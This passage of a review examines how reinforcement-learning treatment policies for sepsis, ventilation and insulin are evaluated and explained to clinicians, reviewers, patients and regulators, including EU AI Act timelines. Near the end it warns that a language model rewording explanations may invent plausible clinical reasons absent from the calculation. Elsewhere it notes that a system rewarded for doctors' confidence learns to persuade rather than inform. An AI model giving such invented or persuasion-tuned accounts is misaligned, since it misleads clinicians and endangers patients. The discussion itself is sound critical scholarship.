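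The length of the time step also affects the results. Sun's *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* compared several lengths and found the best and most stable results overall with steps of one or two hours, rather than the usual four.

Most explanations of a misaligned policy would have looked sound. A feature attribution would probably have put blood pressure and lactate near the top, where clinicians expect them. The number of similar patients would have been just as large, because the error doesn't remove any records. A contrastive explanation would have based its predicted consequences on the same faulty data, and a breakdown of the value by type of reward would still have added up.

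A clinician could have found the error in a single patient's chart if the display showed clock times. The clinician would easily notice a blood pressure from 11:30 listed among the reasons for starting a vasopressor at 09:00. A review of influential records could also reveal the error, provided that the reviewers saw the original chart, because the processed four-hour row doesn't include the times. Developers could also state which readings are available to the policy when it gives advice. A clinician could then ask how the policy could use the average for a period that has just begun.

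An odd recommendation might prompt someone to investigate. For example, any intensive care doctor should be suspicious of a policy that advises against vasopressors when blood pressure is very low. But confounding can also produce this advice, so the doctor would still need the timed records to find the cause.

### Vasopressin timing in septic shock

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, provides the most detailed recent evidence for a learned sepsis policy. The policy covers only the hourly decision of whether to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. The team trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

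No patient was assigned to the policy. All the results come from records of what clinicians had already done.

The policy favoured using vasopressin earlier and much more often than clinicians did. In the outside hospitals, it recommended the drug for 87% of patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for clinicians.

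The policy scored an estimated 31 points higher than clinicians in these hospitals under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated lead was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, so those data don't rule out that the policy is much worse than clinicians' own. Both leads are hard to interpret. According to Murray and colleagues, the reward included −20 for a death and +1 for a fall in norepinephrine dose. A lead of 31 points is larger than the penalty for a death, so it can't be a measure of lives saved.

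Few patients received exactly the treatment that the policy recommended. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and clinicians started it, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour. If these 2,362 patients were all in the outside hospitals, about 500 others there neither received the drug nor had it recommended. Care would then have matched the policy from start to finish for roughly 850 of 10,217 patients (8%), and an evaluation with strict weights would count only those patients.

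Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared mortality according to whether clinicians' choices matched the policy's in each hour, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the choices matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). This comparison uses far more of the records than strict weighting would.

To see how easily a hidden factor could explain the result, the team calculated an E-value. If R is the relative risk, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1, the formula is:

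E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

When an outcome is common, as death is in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the relative risk. Here its inverse is R = 1/√0.81 = 1.11, which gives the reported E-value of 1.46. An unmeasured variable could therefore explain the whole result if it were associated with both receiving treatment that matched the policy and dying, with a risk ratio of 1.46 for each. Risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to move the upper end of the interval to 1.

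The source of the infection and the time at which clinicians dealt with it could be such factors, and the data included neither. A team that drains an abscess quickly may also start vasopressin promptly, and an analysis of the records would then attribute the benefit of the drainage to the vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that earlier use of the drug may reflect closer monitoring of the patient.

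The study included several careful checks. In one, the researchers tested whether following the policy was linked to dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, which no treatment should affect. They found no clear link. Following the policy was also associated with lower mortality in each of the outside datasets.

In other checks, the results were no longer statistically significant when the discount factor was 0.95 instead of 0.99 (the odds ratio moved to 0.91 and its interval included 1), when the steps were two hours instead of one, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. A clinician has no medical reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour ones, so a benefit that depends on that choice deserves some doubt.

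Murray and colleagues also question the comparison with simpler rules. Kalimouttou and colleagues found that three such rules were associated with worse survival than clinicians' usual care. One was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine passed 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is late by current standards. Murray and colleagues suggest starting it at 0.25, at a lactate level above 2, or six hours after the onset of shock. If one of these simpler rules did as well as the learned policy, hospitals could use it instead.

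Randomized trials suggest that vasopressin has a more modest effect. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The death rates in the 3,959-patient trial of early versus late vasopressin correspond to an odds ratio of about 0.95. Murray and colleagues consider the OVISS result higher than expected and a reason for caution.

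These trials did not test the policy. The policy could in principle do better than a rule of starting vasopressin early in everyone, because it could pick out the patients who benefit. But it recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, which leaves limited room for selection, though the exact hour of starting might still matter. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at these decisions. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomized trials before anyone uses the policy at the bedside.

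### Ventilator settings and insulin doses

In 2021, *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reported an estimated return of 83.3 for VentAI, a learned policy for mechanical ventilation, compared with 51.1 for physicians' care. The figures came from past records, so no patient was assigned to VentAI.

VentPilot, which Lee and colleagues published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* on 1 October 2026, comes closer to an outcome that clinicians can interpret. The system learned from 3,002 adults and took account of intensive care doctors' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reports that patients whose care was closer to its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients in Seoul, and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers weighted the comparison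 to adjust for recorded differences, but they did not assign anyone to care guided by VentPilot.

Ventilator-free days are days on which a patient is alive and breathing without the machine, usually counted over 28 days. A gain of three days would matter to patients. But doctors may agree with an algorithm more readily when a patient is easy to manage, and such patients come off the ventilator sooner anyway. The larger gain also came from the smaller group.

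The VentPilot team separately used fitted Q-evaluation, which favoured the policy over clinicians' decisions. Nonalgorithmic points out that this result is in units of the system's reward, so it doesn't confirm the difference in days. Both analyses also rely on past records and could be confounded in the same way.

Another ventilation project, IntelliLung, follows patients during treatment. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system learns from past records by reinforcement learning. The protocol, *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, sets out an international study that measures how much of the time clinicians' settings match the system's recommendations. The study is a useful test of whether the system works with live data, and it could reveal a timing error like the one in the sepsis studies. But it is observational and doesn't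 assign patients to the system's advice. A system that merely copied clinicians would also score well on agreement.

A randomized trial is feasible in this field. *Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) randomly assigned critically ill adults to a ventilator that adjusts its own settings or to conventional ventilation under a protocol, and compared ventilator-free days at day 28. A trial of VentPilot could use the same outcome and a similar design.

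In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a learned policy to guide insulin doses for 16 people with type 2 diabetes. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. All 16 were assigned to the policy, so the result doesn't depend on which patients happened to receive treatment that matched it.

However, the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement in glucose was due to the policy. Blood glucose often falls when clinicians adjust insulin in the ordinary way, and people who enter a study when their glucose is high tend to have lower readings later. The trial does show that clinicians could use the policy on a small group and that glucose improved while they did, but 16 people are too few to reveal a rare but dangerous drop in glucose.

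An insulin policy is easier to test than a sepsis treatment policy, because glucose responds within hours and clinicians can correct a poor dose the same day. A sepsis trial has to measure mortality, which takes longer, and would need to be much larger. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 30%, researchers would need about 3,800 patients in each group, and more if they assigned whole hospitals to one strategy at a time.

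Such a trial would also test something slightly different from what off-policy evaluation estimates. The formulas assume that clinicians follow the policy at every step, but in practice they may accept its vasopressor recommendation and change the fluid. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* describes a trial of vasopressin thresholds in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, in which each patient's clinicians decide whether to follow the assigned strategy. A trial of a learned policy run the same way would measure what happens to patients when clinicians receive the policy's advice and act on only some of it.

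## How the needs differ by reader and by setting

A hospital committee decides whether to install a learned policy, a clinician uses it to choose one patient's dose, and a patient or relative may have to agree to the treatment. An explanation that one of them needs may be useless to another.

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Creators build or own the system. Operators enter data and read the output, and executors make decisions informed by that output. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect. Data-subjects are the people whose records trained the system, and examiners test or audit it. One person can hold several roles. For example, a doctor who enters a patient's data and then acts on the system's advice is both an operator and an executor.

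In medicine, Tomsett and colleagues debated who the executor is. The doctor chooses among treatments and is responsible for the choice, but the patient makes the final decision. In septic shock the patient is often too ill to speak, so a relative may have to decide instead.

### The clinician at the bedside

The bedside clinician has to choose a dose, often within minutes. The studies of intensive care clinicians suggest that for this decision they need to see how the recommended dose compares with realistic alternatives, how many similar patients the recommendation is based on, and what information the system lacks.

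It is less clear whether junior and senior clinicians need different things. Rahman and colleagues conclude from 14 interviews that explanations are more useful to novices, because experts can fall back on their own judgement, but the support for this is thin. Only two participants linked the need for explanations to experience, and the quotation illustrating this comes from a senior nurse talking about junior staff. Only three of the 14 had less than ten years' experience. Six participants linked the need to the complexity of the patient's condition and the decision, which would apply to a senior doctor as well.

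Junior and senior doctors may need different explanations because they have different questions. A junior doctor who sees "vasopressor" on the screen may not know that fluid is also a reasonable choice, so they need to see the alternatives and some sign of when to call for help. A senior doctor already knows the alternatives, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians would use such a tool mainly for confirmation and look at the explanation when its output surprised them.

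Rahman and colleagues asked about alerts. Clinicians may want more explanation for a treatment recommendation, such as the drug doses the AI Clinician recommends, than for an alert. One senior doctor would have trusted a tool to list the patients to see first, but added, "I do not trust it to tell me what dose of drug to use".

Clinicians also pass explanations on to colleagues. A junior doctor in the same study expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, because people trust written data more than a colleague's intuition. If someone quotes "62 against 56" in an argument over a patient, the other clinician won't hear that the 62 came from 20 past patients unless that number is part of the message.

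### Reviewers, developers and safety officers

Before a hospital uses a policy, clinical reviewers have to judge whether it is ready. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give these reviewers three options: deploy the policy, train it further, or change the definition of the problem. A bedside clinician never has the third option. Reviewers therefore have the greatest need to see what the reward counts and what penalty for lasting harm would change the recommendation, because the hospital can still ask for a different reward.

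Reviewers also need a summary of what the policy does across many patients. Retzlaff and colleagues want explanations that domain experts can understand and that allow comparison with an untrained model. For a sepsis policy, a comparison with usual practice or a simple written rule would be more useful, since no hospital is considering an untrained policy. Reviewers have weeks, so they can read whole charts with clock times, and a clinician who did so could find the timing error described earlier.

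Developers need explanations to decide what to fix, even in a program they built themselves. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for broad-XAI*, Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2023) give the example of move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol. David Silver, a researcher at AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, reportedly had no idea why the program had chosen that move until he examined its calculations. Developers of a treatment policy also need access to its calculations, including the counts behind each estimate and the records that most influence it.

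Developers are also poor judges of what clinicians want. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) showed 14 doctors different sequences of evidence about a neural network that predicted death from heart failure within a year. The doctors rated their confidence in the network, and 30 computer scientists with a background in machine learning estimated an average doctor's rating.

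The computer scientists expected doctors to be most confident after a sequence that included everything except the training method, but doctors rated four other sequences higher. Changing a patient's features and seeing how the predicted risk changed seemed to raise doctors' confidence a good deal, while learning whether the patient had survived added little. The computer scientists had predicted the opposite. The longest sequence did worse than some shorter ones. Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistically significant results.

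Another weakness of the study as a guide to design is that its system used reinforcement learning to choose which evidence to show, with the doctor's confidence as the reward. A program trained this way will learn to show whatever persuades doctors, whether or not the underlying model is right.

The hospital's safety officer decides whether to keep the system running, restrict it or switch it off, often after something has gone wrong. That requires a record of what advice clinicians saw and what they did with it, as well as a way to find the situations in which the policy is most dangerous. Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, offer a method for the second task. Alongside the usual value of an action, they train a separate estimate of its risk:

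Q_risk(s, a) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

The term c is the penalty for breaking a safety rule at each step. A state is safety-critical if the policy's chosen action there has a Q_risk above a set threshold. Developers can then attack the policy in those states to look for weaknesses. In simulated tasks, attacking at half of the opportunities cut one program's safety by about 72%, and the team could repair the policy without retraining it.

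A threshold on risk alone would be little use in intensive care. In the worked example, if the only cost is 1 for a death and there is no discounting, Q_risk is 0.19 for the vasopressor and 0.22 for fluid. A threshold of 0.15 would flag both treatments, because the patient is at high risk whatever the treatment. A safety officer would learn more from the excess risk over the lowest-risk option, which is 3 percentage points for fluid and zero for the vasopressor.

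### Patients and regulators

A patient has to decide whether to accept the treatment and may later want to challenge it. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a terminally ill patient, whose best treatment depends on how they weigh length of life against quality of life. A policy cannot learn this preference from the records.

In the earlier example, the vasopressor saves 3 more lives per 100 patients than fluid but leaves 6 more people with lasting harm. A patient or relative could be asked which of these matters more. They can answer without knowing what a Q-value is, but they need to know both numbers, whether the numbers are very uncertain, and whether anyone has tested the system on patients.

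The clinician usually has to give that answer. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, point out that patients and colleagues can also see treatment advice, so clinicians may have to translate the system's explanations for them. A display that only an intensive care specialist can follow makes this harder.

A regulator decides whether a company may sell the system, and for which patients. The decision depends on evidence about the whole policy, and on its intended use and known limits. An explanation of one recommendation helps the regulator mainly as an example of what clinicians will see.

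The table shows how each need applies to each reader. "Study" means that clinicians voiced or showed the need in a study, and "argued" means that the need follows from the decision the reader has to make. A dash marks a need that is less central to that decision.

| Reader | What the reward counts | Which decisions mattered | Risk and amount of data | Alternatives | What the system doesn't know | Tests of the whole policy |
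|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside clinician | Study | Argued | Study | Study | Study | Study |
| Reviewer before deployment | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued | Argued |
| Developer | Argued | Argued | Argued | – | Argued | Argued |
| Safety officer | – | Argued | Argued | – | Argued | Argued |
| Regulator | Argued | – | Argued | – | Argued | Argued |
| Patient or relative | Argued | – | Argued | Argued | – | Argued |

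Only the first row is based on studies of the readers themselves. The other rows are hypotheses that interviews with reviewers, safety officers and patients could show to be wrong.

### Roles, levels and phases

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role, as a table like this does, confuses what they know with what they need. An auditor may want to inspect single features and single cases, as a developer does, without having the developer's training. The paper also objects that role-based accounts treat roles as fairly static. A doctor may sit on the review committee on Monday afternoon and treat a patient with septic shock that night, with the same expertise but a different decision to make and a different amount of time to make it.

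*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) studied how people in industry deal with interpretability. It distinguishes builders, breakers and consumers of a model, and found that their tasks vary with the stage of the work, from first concept to deployment. It also found that people settle what counts as interpretable by negotiating. In a hospital, reviewers and developers would therefore have to agree on the display.

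Dazeley and colleagues sort explanations by how much intention they describe, but don't assign them to particular readers. The lowest level explains how the latest input affected the output, as a chart of laboratory values does. The second gives the program's current goal. The third explains how the program took account of other people's intentions, and the fourth explains how it took account of what those people expect of it.

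A feature chart leaves out the goal, which belongs to the second level. But explanations at the higher levels could mislead. The AI Clinician calculates its values as if clinicians would follow its later advice. It doesn't predict what a particular doctor intends, so a screen that explained the advice in terms of the doctor's intentions would describe something the program doesn't compute.

Retzlaff and colleagues organize the needs by phase. During development, specialists in reinforcement learning need explanations that let them compare versions of a model. Domain experts join the specialists during learning, to give the program feedback, and during evaluation. End users come in at deployment and need fast, concise explanations that are unlikely to distract them. The phases can repeat, for instance when evaluation shows that the reward was wrong.

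Of these accounts, the one based on phases fits a hospital best, because the phases follow the decisions. The learning phase is an exception, because Retzlaff and colleagues imagine an expert who corrects the program as it learns, whereas a sepsis policy learns from old patient records. The clinicians who treated those patients unknowingly supplied its training examples, and no one can ask them why they held back fluid.

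A quick, brief explanation may not be enough for an end user who has to choose a disputed dose. But seven of the 14 clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations that were simple, concise or optional. A short answer with the detail one click away would suit the same doctor when working at night and when sitting in a committee meeting.

### Minutes or weeks to decide

The best-documented case of advice under extreme time pressure comes from emergency calls in Copenhagen. Amann and colleagues examined a system that listens to calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions, and dispatchers recognize about 75% of cases on their own. On recordings of past calls, the system found more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster.

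In a randomized trial, however, dispatchers with the system recognized cardiac arrest no better than those without it, because they rarely acted adequately on its alerts. The system gave no reason or confidence level for its alerts, and many were false alarms. Amann and colleagues think a lack of trust may explain the result. The trial can't show whether an explanation would have helped, since nobody received one.

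They consider two ways to improve the system. Without explanations, the system would need excellent trial evidence and good training for dispatchers. But a trial only works if dispatchers act on the alerts, and they have little reason to do so until the trial produces evidence. With explanations, the screen could highlight the words that triggered the alert, and the dispatcher could judge them at a glance. Someone would then have to check that the highlighted words actually triggered it.

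Amann and colleagues add that without a reason, a dispatcher can only obey the alert or ignore it, and they doubt that such a system supports decisions. By the same standard, a sepsis policy that displays a single dose gives the clinician little to reason with. Ranked alternatives, shown with their evidence, let the clinician weigh the options instead of only accepting or rejecting one.

They conclude that each system needs its own assessment, which should cover technical feasibility, how well the explanations have been validated, the setting, the system's role in the decision, and its users. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, also uses cases, comparing four kinds of decision support that range from a tool without explanations to a causal model involving moral concepts. The contrast between two treatments shows why a single standard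 would fail, although assessing every system separately takes a lot of work.

### Septic shock and diabetes

In septic shock, a clinician may have only minutes to decide, and the patient can't take part in the decision. The effect of treatment on blood pressure appears quickly, but the AI Clinician's reward is based on an outcome up to 90 days later. Norepinephrine is also easier to undo than fluid. It wears off within minutes once the infusion stops, although any harm it has done may last, while several litres of fluid can take days to remove. Advice to give a large volume of fluid therefore needs better support in advance than advice to try a low dose of norepinephrine and reassess in ten minutes.

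Someone with type 2 diabetes can often discuss a change of treatment over weeks. But when a phone app suggests insulin doses, the patient enters the data, makes the decision and is affected by the result. Tomsett and colleagues describe the user of a route-planning app in the same position, as operator, executor and decision-subject at once. The patient must therefore be able to use the explanation without a doctor present.

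The patient can also check some of the app's predictions. If it predicts that glucose will fall by the evening, the patient can see that evening whether it did, and after a few weeks has a record of how the app performs for their own body and diet. Checking works much less well for damage to the eyes and kidneys, which takes years to appear. A severe drop in glucose is immediately dangerous and may be too rare to occur during a few weeks of good predictions. Both risks need explaining in advance, even to patients who are used to the app.

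### Firm and disputed guidelines

A recommendation needs a stronger reason when it contradicts a firm guideline than when it settles an open question. Suppose, for example, that a policy picks the better of two treatments 80% of the time, whichever one is better, and that it recommends against the guideline.

| Clinician's view before seeing the advice | Chance that the policy's treatment is better |
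|---|---|
| 90% sure that the guideline treatment is better | (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31% |
| No preference (50%) | (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80% |

The first clinician should keep to the guideline and the second should follow the policy, although the system gave both the same advice. The first clinician would have reason to switch only if the policy were right more than 90% of the time, or if the screen showed something about this patient that the guideline doesn't cover. For sepsis treatment, nobody knows the true value of the figure assumed to be 80% here.

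When a guideline leaves the choice open, as with the timing of vasopressin, the clinician mainly needs to know how the options compare and how much data supports the comparison.

### First use, long familiarity and scarce tests

Rahman and colleagues find that explanations matter most for establishing initial trust. Their claim that the need then fades is a plausible prediction, but they interviewed each clinician only once, so they did not observe trust in an AI tool growing over months. None of the 14 clinicians had used AI-driven decision support at work. Eleven had used simpler tools, such as rule-based scores, and three had worked only on paper.

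A treatment policy's advice is harder to check than an alert, so long use could make clinicians comfortable with the policy without making them better at judging its advice. If the developer retrains the policy, it may give different advice in situations that clinicians thought they understood, and they would then need to know what had changed.

Nine of the 14 participants said that evidence and clinical usefulness influenced their trust, and two mentioned endorsement by respected colleagues. A hospital can provide evidence and endorsements before first use, so trust would depend less on the explanation at the bedside.

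Clinicians also need explanations more where they have few other ways to check the advice. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* makes this case for low- and middle-income countries. A doctor who can't order another test or ask a subspecialist has to judge the output from the explanation alone. Clinicians also need to know whose records a learned policy was trained on. A count of 400 similar patients is less reassuring if they were all treated in Boston, with drugs and monitors that the local hospital lacks.

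### Telecommunications networks and forestry robots

Other fields that use reinforcement learning have the same variety of readers. Arana-Catania, Sonee and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable reinforcement and causal learning for improving trust to 6G stakeholders*, consider the next generation of mobile networks, which learned policies would help to run. They object that most research on explanations ignores who will read them, although network providers, legal authorities and end users have different goals. If a policy moves capacity from one area to another, an engineer might ask which setting to change, an authority whether emergency calls kept their priority, and a customer why a call dropped.

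They also recommend describing a task as a series of sub-goals, each with its own reward. This could carry over to medicine. A sepsis policy might have one sub-goal of restoring blood pressure and another of taking the patient off vasopressors, and the screen could show which one currently applies. A clinician who thought the patient was already at the second would see the disagreement immediately.

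Methods for testing an explanation carry over less well from network engineering to medicine. An engineer can usually try a new policy on a small part of a network, compare it with the rest and switch it off again. In a hospital, such a comparison is a clinical trial and needs a clinical trial's safeguards.

Retzlaff and colleagues use the example of a robot that identifies tree species in a forest. It has to cross difficult ground and deal with bystanders as well as its operator. A bystander needs to know immediately where the robot is going but doesn't need to know why. Similarly, a nurse starting a shift first needs to know what the system has recommended and whether anyone has acted on it.

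### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements that concern several of these readers. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Neither article prescribes a particular method of explanation.

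Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply to high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in Annex III. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include both articles. A sepsis policy sold as a medical device would normally fall under the 2028 date.

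Some policies may be exempt from these duties for longer. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, explains that systems already on the market before the new dates need not comply unless someone significantly modifies them, though systems for public authorities have their own later deadline. A learned policy's exemption could therefore depend on whether retraining on new records counts as a significant modification. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) also describes a provisional agreement from May to limit the requirements for medical devices where device law already imposes similar ones.

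Article 86 of the EU AI Act is the closest thing patients have to a right to an explanation. It entitles people to a clear account of the AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, which leaves out most medical devices, so a patient whose doctor followed a sepsis policy would usually have no claim under it. Annex III does include systems that classify emergency calls, so someone affected by a tool like the one in Copenhagen might have a claim. Article 86 itself has not been postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system have, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before December 2027.

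Hospitals have a duty as well. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organizations using high-risk systems must still make sure the people overseeing those systems are competent. For a treatment policy, competence should include knowing what a Q-value assumes.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022 guidance that it has since revised, the Food and Drug Administration said that clinicians are unlikely to have time for such a review when a decision is urgent. By that reasoning, a policy for septic shock is less likely to meet the condition than a tool that advises professionals, rather than patients, on planned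 changes in diabetes treatment.

Under this condition, an explanation works better if it shows the real basis of the advice. The chart of laboratory values in the 2023 sepsis study explained only how the program had grouped the patient, although a clinician would take it for the basis of the advice.

### Rewording the reasons for each reader

A hospital could use a language model to turn one set of facts into a different text for each reader. In the worked example, the facts might be a predicted survival of 81% with the vasopressor, based on 20 past patients, and 78% with fluid, based on 400. An intensive care doctor could read that the data don't show which treatment gives better survival. A relative could read, just as accurately, that doctors have two reasonable treatments and don't know which is better.

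The model could also write that the system recommends the vasopressor "because lactate is high", even though those facts don't include lactate. A language model trained on medical text can easily supply a reason that makes clinical sense but played no part in the calculation. Clinicians may be slow to notice, because they trust plausible reasons. Twelve of the 14 participants in Rahman and colleagues' study linked trust to agreement with their own thinking.

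Checking the wording takes two steps. The first is to compare the text with the facts and reject any number or causal claim that doesn't appear in them. The second is to compare the facts with the policy. Shefin and colleagues report errors of up to 33.5% in the risk estimates shown in their explanations. With an error that large, the true figure for a stated 19% risk of death could be about 13% or 25%, and the reader would get the wrong figure however carefully the text was worded.

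Explaining a policy in fixed wording avoids invented reasons. The method that xSRL extends, an earlier one from the same researchers, labels groups of states in English using only statements the user has defined beforehand. In a hospital, clinicians could define statements such as "blood pressure is low", but such a system can't answer a question nobody foresaw.

Omissions are harder to catch than invented claims, because every remaining sentence may be true. Amann and colleagues warn that an explanation can accurately reflect a model's decision and still mislead by leaving parts out. A version for relatives that dropped the number 20 would be easier to read, but it would make the vasopressor look like the better-supported choice. A hospital could prevent this by deciding in advance which facts every version must include, such as the risk of death, the number of similar patients, and the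 main alternative.

If patients can question the language model directly, for example through a hospital chatbot that explains a treatment, the system would also have to make clear that it is a machine. The *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the postponement in the EU doesn't cover the transparency rules for AI systems that interact directly with people.

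## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can be accurate and suited to its reader without changing a patient's treatment. It may change how much clinicians like the system, how confident they feel, how often they agree with it, or how good their decisions are. Patients benefit only from better decisions, but liking, confidence and agreement are much easier to measure.

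These outcomes can come apart. In the 2023 study of 24 clinicians, a feature attribution chart made recommendations seem more useful, while agreement with the policy stayed about the same as without the chart. More agreement would not have settled the matter either. Suppose a patient can have one of two treatments, and the system recommends the better one in a share p of cases. Then:

share of good decisions = p × F_right + (1 − p) × (1 − F_wrong)

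F_right is how often clinicians follow correct advice, and F_wrong is how often they follow wrong advice. The table uses made-up numbers to compare an explanation that only persuades with one that helps clinicians tell good advice from bad.

| Explanation | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Good decisions if 70% of advice is right | Good decisions if 40% of advice is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
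| None | 60% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 80% | 62% | 44% |
| Informative | 80% | 40% | 74% | 68% |

When 70% of the advice is right, clinicians agree with the system 80% of the time after a persuasive explanation and 68% of the time after an informative one, but they make better decisions after the informative one. When most of the advice is wrong, persuasive explanations harm their decisions. The persuasive explanation would rank first in both cases if an experiment measured only agreement.

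### What researchers have measured

*A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) covered work from 2017 to 2025 and found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve decisions. Its framework sorts the content of explanations into reasons, confidence and counterfactuals. In the worked example, a reason would be that more patients stabilize on the vasopressor than on fluid. The confidence would be low because only 20 past patients received the vasopressor. The counterfactual would be how the patient would have fared on fluid.

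Moll and Dorsch also distinguish constructive explanations, which state the reasoning, from supportive ones, which offer visual or textual cues and leave users to infer it. A chart of laboratory values is supportive. Interpreting it takes a tired doctor more effort than reading a sentence, and two doctors may draw different conclusions from it.

Earlier reviews found similar gaps. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) examined 25 studies and listed a lack of user studies among the main limitations. Sixteen studies took their examples from video games, and only six tried a method in more than one situation.

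One study in that review did involve people, who worked with a simulated robot that scanned buildings and advised them on what to do next, such as whether to put on armour. Some of its explanations gave the robot's error rate, for example that it would miss armed gunmen 30% of the time. According to Wells and Bednarz, the study found that explanations could potentially improve performance and trust. That is encouraging, but anyone could score the decisions in this experiment afterwards by whether the building contained gunmen, and sepsis research has no such clear test.

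*Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* (Bekkemoen, 2023) covers 189 studies and lists whether each included a user study. A hospital considering one of these methods can therefore check whether its developers tested it with users.

### Scoring a decision when nobody knows the right treatment

Because chance affects who survives sepsis, the outcome of one case says little about the decision. Researchers use several substitutes.

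Expert consensus is the most common standard for judging decisions. For their experiment with 228 physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues asked five critical care specialists to rate every treatment option for six patients, from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help). The specialists didn't see the AI's advice. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient. Each patient had 14 to 16 options, of which one to four were optimal.

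This method can show whether advice brings ordinary clinicians' decisions closer to those of specialists, but not whether a policy improves on the specialists. If a learned policy found a better treatment that the five specialists disliked, every physician who followed it would score lower.

Testing clinicians with deliberately unsafe advice avoids part of this problem, because doctors who disagree about the best dose can usually agree that certain doses are dangerous. In piloting for the simulation experiment described below, doctors agreed with 93% of the researchers' "safe" and "unsafe" labels. But the method works only for extreme doses, and a clinician who rejects a fivefold overdose may still accept a dose that is moderately too high.

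With simulated patients, researchers can give every doctor the same case without putting anyone at risk. A mannequin and a working monitor are more like a ward than a written case is, but the doctor usually makes only one decision per patient and doesn't see how the patient responds. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) considered having doctors make several decisions per patient, but decided against it because the patients' courses would soon have diverged too much to compare.

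*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025) is a protocol for another substitute, a "Clinician Turing Test" of an assistant for ventilated patients with sepsis and severe lung failure. It starts from the problem that developers need some sign of benefit to justify testing a system on patients but can seldom get one without testing it on them. In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine's answers from a person's. Passing would show that the system's advice is plausible, which is a reasonable condition for a trial but not evidence that the advice is better than usual care.

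### Prescribing with and without an explanation

The most direct test of an explanation for the AI Clinician comes from Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose the next hour's fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients each, of whom the first four were for practice. The doctors saw one of four displays:

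- the patient's data alone
- the data and the doses that past clinicians had given to patients in the same state
- the data and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the data, the recommended doses and a feature attribution

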